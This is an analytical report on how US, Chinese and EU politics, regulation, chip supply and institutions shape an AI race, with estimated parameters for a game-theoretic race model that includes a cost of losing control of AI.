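Americans are more worried about AI than their president is. Most voters in the November midterm elections thought AI did more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of respondents to an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. When asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76% opposed it.

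Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres or related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. The count comes from an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

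It is harder to tell how much data centres influenced the election result. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already disliked the administration may have adopted opposition to data centres along with other views, and voters were more concerned about the economy and prices.

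The survey also shows why opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how much Americans fear losing control of AI. Asked for their reasons in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Voters could therefore slow American AI by making sites and electricity harder to get, while caring little about how developers test their models. In a race model, that would slow the growth of American compute but have little effect on the cost of lost control, C.

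### Who decides?

Trump can change federal policy faster than anyone else, but others influence what he does, as with the shorter testing period in the June order. He also influences them. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, which they did 11 days later. Lau and colleagues report that the affair increased support in both parties for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

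From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That will let them summon executives, demand documents and set the agenda. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need two-thirds of both houses, which means 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone votes. A strict federal AI law is therefore unlikely before the next presidential election unless Trump or many Republicans support it. Democrats could attach smaller measures to bills that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill.

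Within these limits, the companies decide how fast to train. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work without asking the government, and no federal law would have stopped them from continuing. States can require disclosure, and local governments can refuse building permits.

Treating the United States as one player is therefore a fair simplification for chip exports and negotiations with China, where the president and his departments control the main decisions, but a poor one for the pace of research. A more realistic model would include several American companies that choose how careful to be, and a government that changes the rewards and penalties they face. The companies and the government could want different things at the same time, as they did in September.

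### Does the race justify weak rules?

Officials and companies often use competition with China as an argument against regulation. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it depends on three assumptions:

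- Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows companies down considerably.
- The extra speed improves national security by more than the missing oversight harms it.

Abiri rejects all three. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. He also cites research that generally found environmental rules had small effects on competitiveness. Third, he argues that unregulated developers would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems more likely, and that these threaten the winning country as well as the losing one. If every government deregulates to get ahead, each gives up its safeguards and none gets further ahead.

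The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead and the American lead has stayed at several months for years. The comparison with environmental law also has limits. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident probably burdens a frontier developer very little, as Abiri would expect, but a six-month halt to training would plainly delay its work.

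His third point is harder to answer. Anyone who accepts weaker oversight to move faster has to show that the months gained are worth the added risk, and American officials have published no estimate that does so. Executive Order 14409 asserts that the country leads partly because it refuses to burden its companies, but it doesn't compare that benefit with the harm an accident could cause.

Anthropic makes the best case for prioritizing the US lead over China. With Chinese developers close behind, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules. A larger lead would reduce that pressure, and Anthropic thinks it would also make safety talks with China more productive. This argument supports chip controls and measures against distillation, but not weak safety rules at home, because the lead is meant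 to allow more caution.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to this reply. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by 12 months and enmity is 0.8. With a seven-month lead, Δ is 7/12, or about 0.58, so the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.58/0.8 ≈ 0.73. A lead of just under ten months would allow full safety. If Abiri is right that good regulation causes little delay, the present seven-month lead is already enough for full safety. For example, if the delay were six months instead of 12, Δ would be above 1.

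But in the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, and Trump has said he won't do that. By his estimate, the United States is at least a year ahead, which in this example is enough time for full precautions. His refusal to slow down suggests that he thinks precautions achieve little, that they would take more than a year, or that a bigger lead is valuable in itself. The last explanation fits his words best. If so, a larger lead would give the United States more time for precautions but wouldn't make it more likely to take them.

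### Values for a race model

The ranges below are inferences from public statements and decisions. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from losing control. Rivalry is the coefficient from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. It equals 1 when a player dislikes its rival's advance as much as it values its own.

| Whose view | W | C | Rivalry | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president and his advisers | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–0.8 | Talk of dominance, refusal to slow down, willingness to sell some chips to China |
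| Anthropic's leadership | 0.7–0.9 | Above 1 | 0.7–0.9 | Call for a large lead over China, call for a slower pace, paused work |
| The new majority in Congress | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.6–0.9 | Support for chip limits, audits and incident reports |

Based on official language alone, W would be close to 1. The administration's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies suggests a lower value, because a government that expected coming second to be ruinous would probably not help its rival for export revenue. The decision also lowers the estimate for rivalry.

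C is the least certain of the three. Trump's description of AI as almost completely good could mean that he expects little harm from a system that escapes control, or that he considers an escape unlikely. Models usually treat the two separately, but his statements don't distinguish them. Support in Congress for incident reports could also reflect worries about fraud or hacking, which would justify a much lower C than fear of a global catastrophe.

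For a single American player, W = 0.8, C = 0.4 and rivalry = 0.7 are reasonable starting values while Trump is president. They give the most weight to his views because he controls export policy and can veto new laws. Running the calculation again with C = 2 would show what would change if the people who asked for a slower pace in September were making the decisions.

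## What does China want from AI, and how does it govern it?

China's leaders want AI in every part of the economy, running on Chinese chips and under the Communist Party's control. They also want China to lead the world in AI by 2030. They have said very little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although some of China's leading developers talk about it openly.

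### What the official plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the country's long-term AI goals in a July 2017 plan, five years before ChatGPT. The plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), called for China to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council wanted a first-mover advantage and a stronger national defence. It also hoped AI would help officials keep society stable by noticing shifts in public feeling early.

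The 2017 plan also set targets for China's core AI industry to exceed 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The industry was already worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, three times the target for that year, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Officials decide what counts as core AI industry, so their definition may account for some of this success.

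The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, living standards, government and international cooperation. According to CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The document includes no method for measuring penetration and no target for how capable Chinese models should be.

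In March 2026, China's legislature approved the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan commits to high-end chips and to hardware and software that China controls, according to the translation on the website of WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce. It promises only feasibility studies for the very largest clusters of AI chips.

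Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that many researchers saw new confidence in it and highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures". Chan explains that these measures are meant to overcome American export controls and focus particularly on semiconductors. The government therefore seems more anxious about chips than about models. The plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes.

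At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source, wide use of AI and help for poorer countries (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". He also objected to defining national security too broadly in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

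### Is Beijing racing towards general AI?

Much of the argument is about half a sentence in the five-year plan that encourages exploring paths towards 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* translates this term as "Artificial General Intelligence", and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A participant in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* replies that Chinese plans have used the term since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" is a better translation.

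The writer Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, also reads the term as general-purpose AI. She points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, doesn't mention it. Even if the more ambitious translation is right, half a sentence in a plan of about 140 pages is weak evidence of a race.

Chinese government money mostly goes to goals other than AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to reach AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. A key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is *embodied AI*, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, but doesn't make that comparison for AI models.

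The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces the interest in AGI to local programmes that began in Beijing and other provinces in 2020, and claims that the AI Plus initiative made AGI-linked targets part of national policy. The latter claim is hard to reconcile with the initiative's text, whose numerical targets are all about adoption.

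The Jamestown Foundation is more persuasive when it argues that frontier research and wide adoption support each other, so spending on one isn't evidence against interest in the other. Robots are an example. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that in 2021 scientists in Beijing proposed embodied AI as an alternative route to AGI, that a version is being tested in Wuhan and that a national rollout is planned. Some spending on robots may therefore also support work on AGI.

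Several companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to create AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a road map with three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts for them, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. Wu described AGI as the starting point and superintelligence as the goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products.

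They may be less exceptional now. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". To him, Chinese companies seem to have started taking AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Wu's road map suggests that Alibaba, at least, takes both seriously.

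A shortage of chips would push Chinese companies towards efficiency and cheap applications whatever they or the government wanted, so the focus on adoption is weak evidence of Beijing's goals. The decision to stop H200 chips at the border is better evidence, because a government that expected a race to superintelligence to end before 2030 would probably have let them in.

ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Comprehensive up to date resources*, ChinaTalk found the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. ChinaTalk saw no sign of a national effort to pool resources for AGI.

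The Chinese government seems to want China to stay close to the frontier and become independent of American technology, and seems to let companies pursue AGI without organising a race for it. There would be good reason to revise this view if a state project took chips from competing companies to train one model, or if the government decided to import as many foreign chips as possible.

### What the rules control

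China has no comprehensive AI law. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes layers of administrative rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI-made content. Officials can require a company to register its algorithms, pass a security assessment, block prohibited content and correct problems.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on services that imitate human personalities and relationships took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents.

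Chinese officials use "safety" to cover politically sensitive information and threats to social stability as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects could satisfy the content rules and still help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without the assessment those rules require for public services.

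China has begun to address catastrophic risks, mostly through guidance. A national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It discusses loss of human control, but companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework. In the five-year plan, the government promised risk management throughout an AI system's life. In October 2026, the party leadership and the State Council called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. VOA notes that government agencies still have to work out standards, enforcement and companies' duties.

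The five-year plan also endorses "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum that Chinese regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. This can work well for fraud or addictive chatbots, because early cases harm few people and show regulators what to fix. It works poorly for a system that escapes control, because the first serious case could be catastrophic.

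The Chinese government could use its existing rules against such risks. It already has a register of algorithms and requires security assessments, and it can impose nationwide requirements quickly. If the leadership became worried about loss of control, it could add new tests faster than the US Congress could pass a law.

The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned on 16 November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than the party's. The journal did not call for slower development.

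### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The State Council has supported open source since the 2017 plan. Under AI Plus, it encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' degrees and to recognise it when assessing staff. Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina's forum that when compute is scarce, it makes sense for DeepSeek to give its models away and compete on efficiency. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines also provide the chips, which a Chinese company may not have.

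The strategy has won many users. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers now base more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open model family, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on it. But most of these users pay nothing to the companies that make the models, which is one reason Chinese companies earn so much less than American ones.

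The Chinese government gains influence when other countries build their services on Chinese models, because those countries then need American models less and their engineers learn to work with Chinese tools. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

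This policy may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leaders of Chinese AI companies felt no government pressure to close their models, but press reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan doesn't stop companies such as Alibaba from keeping more of their models closed.

Chinese companies have good reasons to publish their models and research while they trail American companies, because they need users and have few secrets that the leaders would want. Those reasons weaken as they catch up. If they stopped publishing their best models, they could charge more for them, but poorer countries and smaller developers would lose a cheap source of near-frontier AI. American companies would also learn less from Chinese research. A race model should therefore assume less spillover from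 China if its companies close their models.

### Who decides?

The party leadership sets the direction. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, coordinates the AI Plus initiative, while other ministries and the provinces adapt it to their own industries.

Local governments don't always serve the national interest. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. Many government agencies and state-owned companies also run their own small data centres, which compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would. China's total stock of AI chips therefore overstates how many a frontier developer could use in one training run. In its five-year plan, the government tries to solve this with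 central planning and a national network that sends work to idle machines.

Private companies choose which models to build. The five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom over technical methods and spending on state-funded projects. Sun argues that the government influences companies mainly by making its preferred choice the cheapest. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because companies effectively need this compatibility to win large public contracts.

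USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reported in April that Chinese leaders had pushed companies to use domestic hardware but had not put the same pressure on how they train their models. The accusations of distillation therefore don't show that Beijing ordered it.

A company such as DeepSeek can start a training run without asking the Communist Party, but it probably couldn't continue one that the leadership wanted to stop. China could therefore carry out a promise to pause almost as a single actor. But several companies competing for customers and chips set the ordinary pace of research, as in the United States.

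### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants a larger role in writing international rules, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, as CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) reported. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there.

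Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Asian members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Ethiopia and Cameroon. No EU country or major Western democracy signed.

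WAICO is outside the United Nations, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023.

WAICO's stated aims include safe AI and global governance, but Asia Society describes it as an initiative to build infrastructure and skills in poorer countries. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, new centres for AI applications and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places amount to only 1,000 a year for a very large group of countries, so Chinese models and equipment may matter more to members than the training.

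WAICO could help Chinese companies sell abroad and give Beijing votes for its preferred technical standards. It is unlikely to slow frontier development, since China is the only member with companies near the frontier.

### Values for a race model

Outsiders can read China's plans but not the leadership's private discussions, and officials write the plans partly to motivate companies and local governments. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole country. They could also underestimate what China is doing, because a secret project to build superintelligence would not appear in a five-year plan, and satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing.

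The values below are inferences and even less certain than those for the United States.

| Whose view | W | C | Rivalry | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–1.5 | 0.4–0.8 | Adoption targets, refusal of H200 chips, drive for self-reliance, statements on human control |
| Leading developers | 0.5–0.8 | 0.2–1 | 0.3–0.7 | Published weights, talk of AGI and self-improving models |

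The winner's advantage, W, is probably lower for China than for the United States because China can get much of what it wants by following closely behind the leader. It still isn't near zero, because China's leaders clearly fear depending on a rival's technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is also close enough to believe it can catch up.

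The harm from lost control, C, could be greater for Chinese leaders than for the Trump administration, because they have built a political system around control and the party could not control an AI that had escaped human control. Xi repeated his point about human control to Trump on 19 November, according to Global Times (2026). But the evidence that Chinese leaders are concerned about this is mostly statements. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering, The Brussels Times reports, and the government has not limited how capable its companies' models may become.

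Rivalry is hard to estimate because the evidence conflicts. Chinese companies publish models that Americans can use, which suggests that rivalry is low, but the five-year plan describes fierce international competition. Export restrictions on the best Chinese models would be evidence that rivalry is higher.

For a single Chinese player, W = 0.6, C = 0.7 and rivalry = 0.6 are reasonable starting values. A modeller who accepts the Jamestown Foundation's argument should also try W = 0.9, which changes the results considerably. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same seven-month lead and 12 months of precautions, the United States can maintain a safety level of 0.97 when China's enmity is 0.6, but only 0.65 when it is 0.9.

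## What does the EU want from AI, and can it affect the race?

The EU wants economic growth from AI, less dependence on foreign suppliers and protection for people's rights. Its leaders no longer think it has to build the best models itself. It can still affect the race through ASML's chip-making machines, access to its market and its rules, but using the strongest of these would also hurt Europe.

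### What the Commission wants

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them directly. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said on 16 September 2026 that Europe doesn't need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. She wants companies to use Europe's high-quality data to build AI models for particular industries. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, has also argued for putting less effort into European frontier models.

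The Commission is more worried about dependence. According to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), the Commission says Europe relies on outside providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the EU's cloud market, and European providers have 13%.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a package of laws in response. It includes a €30 billion factory for the most advanced chips, according to H/Advisors' *Special review* (2026), and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity. In March, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen (2026) had set 2030 as the target date for tripling capacity. The June proposal allows five to seven years, which moves the target to between 2031 and 2033.

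Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the cost at about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The Belfer Center (2026) estimates €300 billion by 2036 and puts present capacity at 12 GW. The spending would not necessarily create European-owned compute, because the draft lets American companies build the data centres. The draft also sorts cloud services for governments into four levels of independence. The Commission expects 70% of government data to need only the lowest level, which requires little more than a data centre in Europe.

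### What has the EU built?

The EU has 19 "AI factories", publicly funded computing centres for researchers and companies. The most powerful has about 25,000 advanced processors. Von der Leyen announced much larger "gigafactories" in February 2025, but the call for bids opened only on 30 July 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the terms, but the deadlines have since moved. Bids for large sites were due on 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December.

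| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| Processors in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Processors after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
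| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026, reportedly extended to 30 December |

If all seven sites reached full size, together they would have 600,000 processors. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is a little more than SpaceX already has at Colossus 2 and less than Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Newer chips would raise the total, but they would also raise the totals of American companies.

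The EU's share of the first phase is €1 billion, which Stan (2026) describes as committed in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments haven't agreed yet. National and private money is supposed to bring the programme to €30 billion, or about $34 billion at the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That is less than 5% of what five American companies are investing this year.

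The Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, but many companies have since become less interested. Industry experts quoted in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubt that enough European companies want to rent chips for training. The rules divide capacity equally between training models and running them, but the experts estimate that current demand is about 30% training and 70% running. Public money covers only the chips, not the buildings, staff or electricity.

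Some bids would be of little use for frontier training even if they succeeded. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a consortium that wants to spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would make it less dependent on any one site, but a large training run works best when its chips are close together.

Construction of the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories hadn't begun by November. The Commission plans to choose the winning bidders in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating, so most of the compute is unlikely to be available before late 2028. Until then, Europe's best hope of a strong model is Mistral, which has its own chips near Paris. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, more than the EU has firmly committed to all seven gigafactories.

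### What does the AI Act require?

The AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 they have had to document how they trained and tested a new model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

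The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 29 days, and the 35,000 H100-equivalents near Paris would reach it in just over eight. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act bill and covers models well behind the frontier. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

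Companies with such models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than a fine. At their August rate of revenue, the maximum fines for the two companies would total about $3.2 billion, roughly a tenth of their combined annual losses.

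The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The first four months were therefore too short to show how strictly the Commission will use its powers. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

The Digital Omnibus is a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delays help companies that use AI to screen job applicants, for example, but leave the duties for general-purpose models in place.

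In a race to superintelligence, the AI Act's biggest gap is that most of its duties apply only if a company offers a model in the EU. A developer could largely avoid them by keeping its best model for its own research. The Act also excludes AI exclusively for military purposes.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that excessive regulation and unclear enforcement drive AI talent and investment out of the EU. *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025) repeats the warning but also blames fragmented funding and too little capital and computing power.

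The AI Act can't explain how the EU first fell behind in frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and American companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in the EU. The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law, yet its best-known frontier developer, DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

A shortage of money and chips explains much more of Europe's lag. In 2025, private investors put 19 to 29 times as much money into American AI companies as into EU ones. The United States also has 18 to 36 times as much compute, based on shares of 72% and 2–4%. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the formula used earlier for China predicts a lag of 14 to 17 months from the compute ratio alone. The measured lag is about 10 to 18 months.

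This doesn't completely rule out an effect of regulation. Chinese developers seem to make up about half of their predicted lag through distillation and other spillovers. If European developers did equally well, they would be only seven to nine months behind. Regulation may account for some of their additional lag, but so could less distillation or the loss of experienced researchers. Strict rules could also have contributed to the shortage of money by discouraging investment.

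Market fragmentation makes it harder for European companies to grow. The two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Cloud and AI Development Act think the problem is the small size of European cloud providers, not a lack of innovation, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). High electricity prices are a smaller obstacle because companies can train their models elsewhere.

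### Who decides?

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it needs the Parliament and national governments to pass new laws, and it needs national money for the gigafactories. Only 18 of the 27 member states joined the agreement to buy computing time together, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the deadline for medium sites was postponed because governments needed time to complete their budget procedures. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable. The programme had already lost another source of money because it moved too slowly. Several governments wanted to use EU recovery funds, but in March KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association,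 warned that they had to sign contracts by June, and the call did not open until the end of July.

EU institutions also give different reasons for building the AI gigafactories. EuroHPC, the joint body that runs the tender, still advertises them for "large-scale frontier AI training" in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), while von der Leyen says Europe can do without frontier development. The potential customers mostly want to run existing models.

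Another dispute is over how far to exclude American suppliers. The Parliament's negotiators want one European standard for independent cloud services instead of 27 national ones, and would extend it to critical private industries, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Some foreign companies call the Commission's proposal discriminatory. The gigafactories will probably use American chips whichever side wins.

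### ASML's machines

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses their export, but the US government strongly influences its decisions because the machines contain American technology, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary builds in San Diego.

The Netherlands has already used its strongest restriction on chipmaking equipment against China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, and since 2023 the Dutch government has also required licences to export the more advanced of ASML's older machines. The government could also block other older machines, spare parts and repairs. But China accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so this could cost the company billions of euros a year. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, since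 its factories process most of the world's supply. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers warned that production could stop.

An embargo could also slow American companies, whose best chips are made mainly in Taiwan on ASML's machines. Europe 2031 projects about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 GW of data centres, only slightly more than the roughly 370 GW it expects the world to have. Fewer new machines would therefore slow the growth of compute within a few years. The machines already in factories would keep working as long as they had parts and maintenance.

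Even a complete freeze in compute wouldn't stop AI progress at once. In the earlier estimate for China, effective compute grew 13-fold a year, partly because algorithms became three times as efficient. If only the algorithms kept improving, progress would continue at

ln(3) / ln(13) ≈ 43%

of its earlier pace. It would probably slow further, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

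This would be an extremely hostile act against a country that Europe depends on for its defence. It would also deprive Europe of chips and invite Washington to cut off the American parts that ASML needs. Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, think countries such as the Netherlands could delay AI programmes, but expect superpowers to develop their own supply chains within a few years. The EU would then have one chance to use its leverage at full strength. Using it might matter a great deal if superintelligence were two or three years away, but much less if it were 15 years away.

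### Access to the market and rules that others follow

If the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the EU market, European companies and public services would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere still had. Mistral's models would be a poor replacement. The developer would lose revenue but could keep using the model for research in the United States or China. An order against an open-weight model would achieve even less, because users could keep the copies they had downloaded.

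American officials could respond by making chips harder to get. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The letters followed a trade deal with the United States, and if that deal broke down, American officials could put pressure on all three companies.

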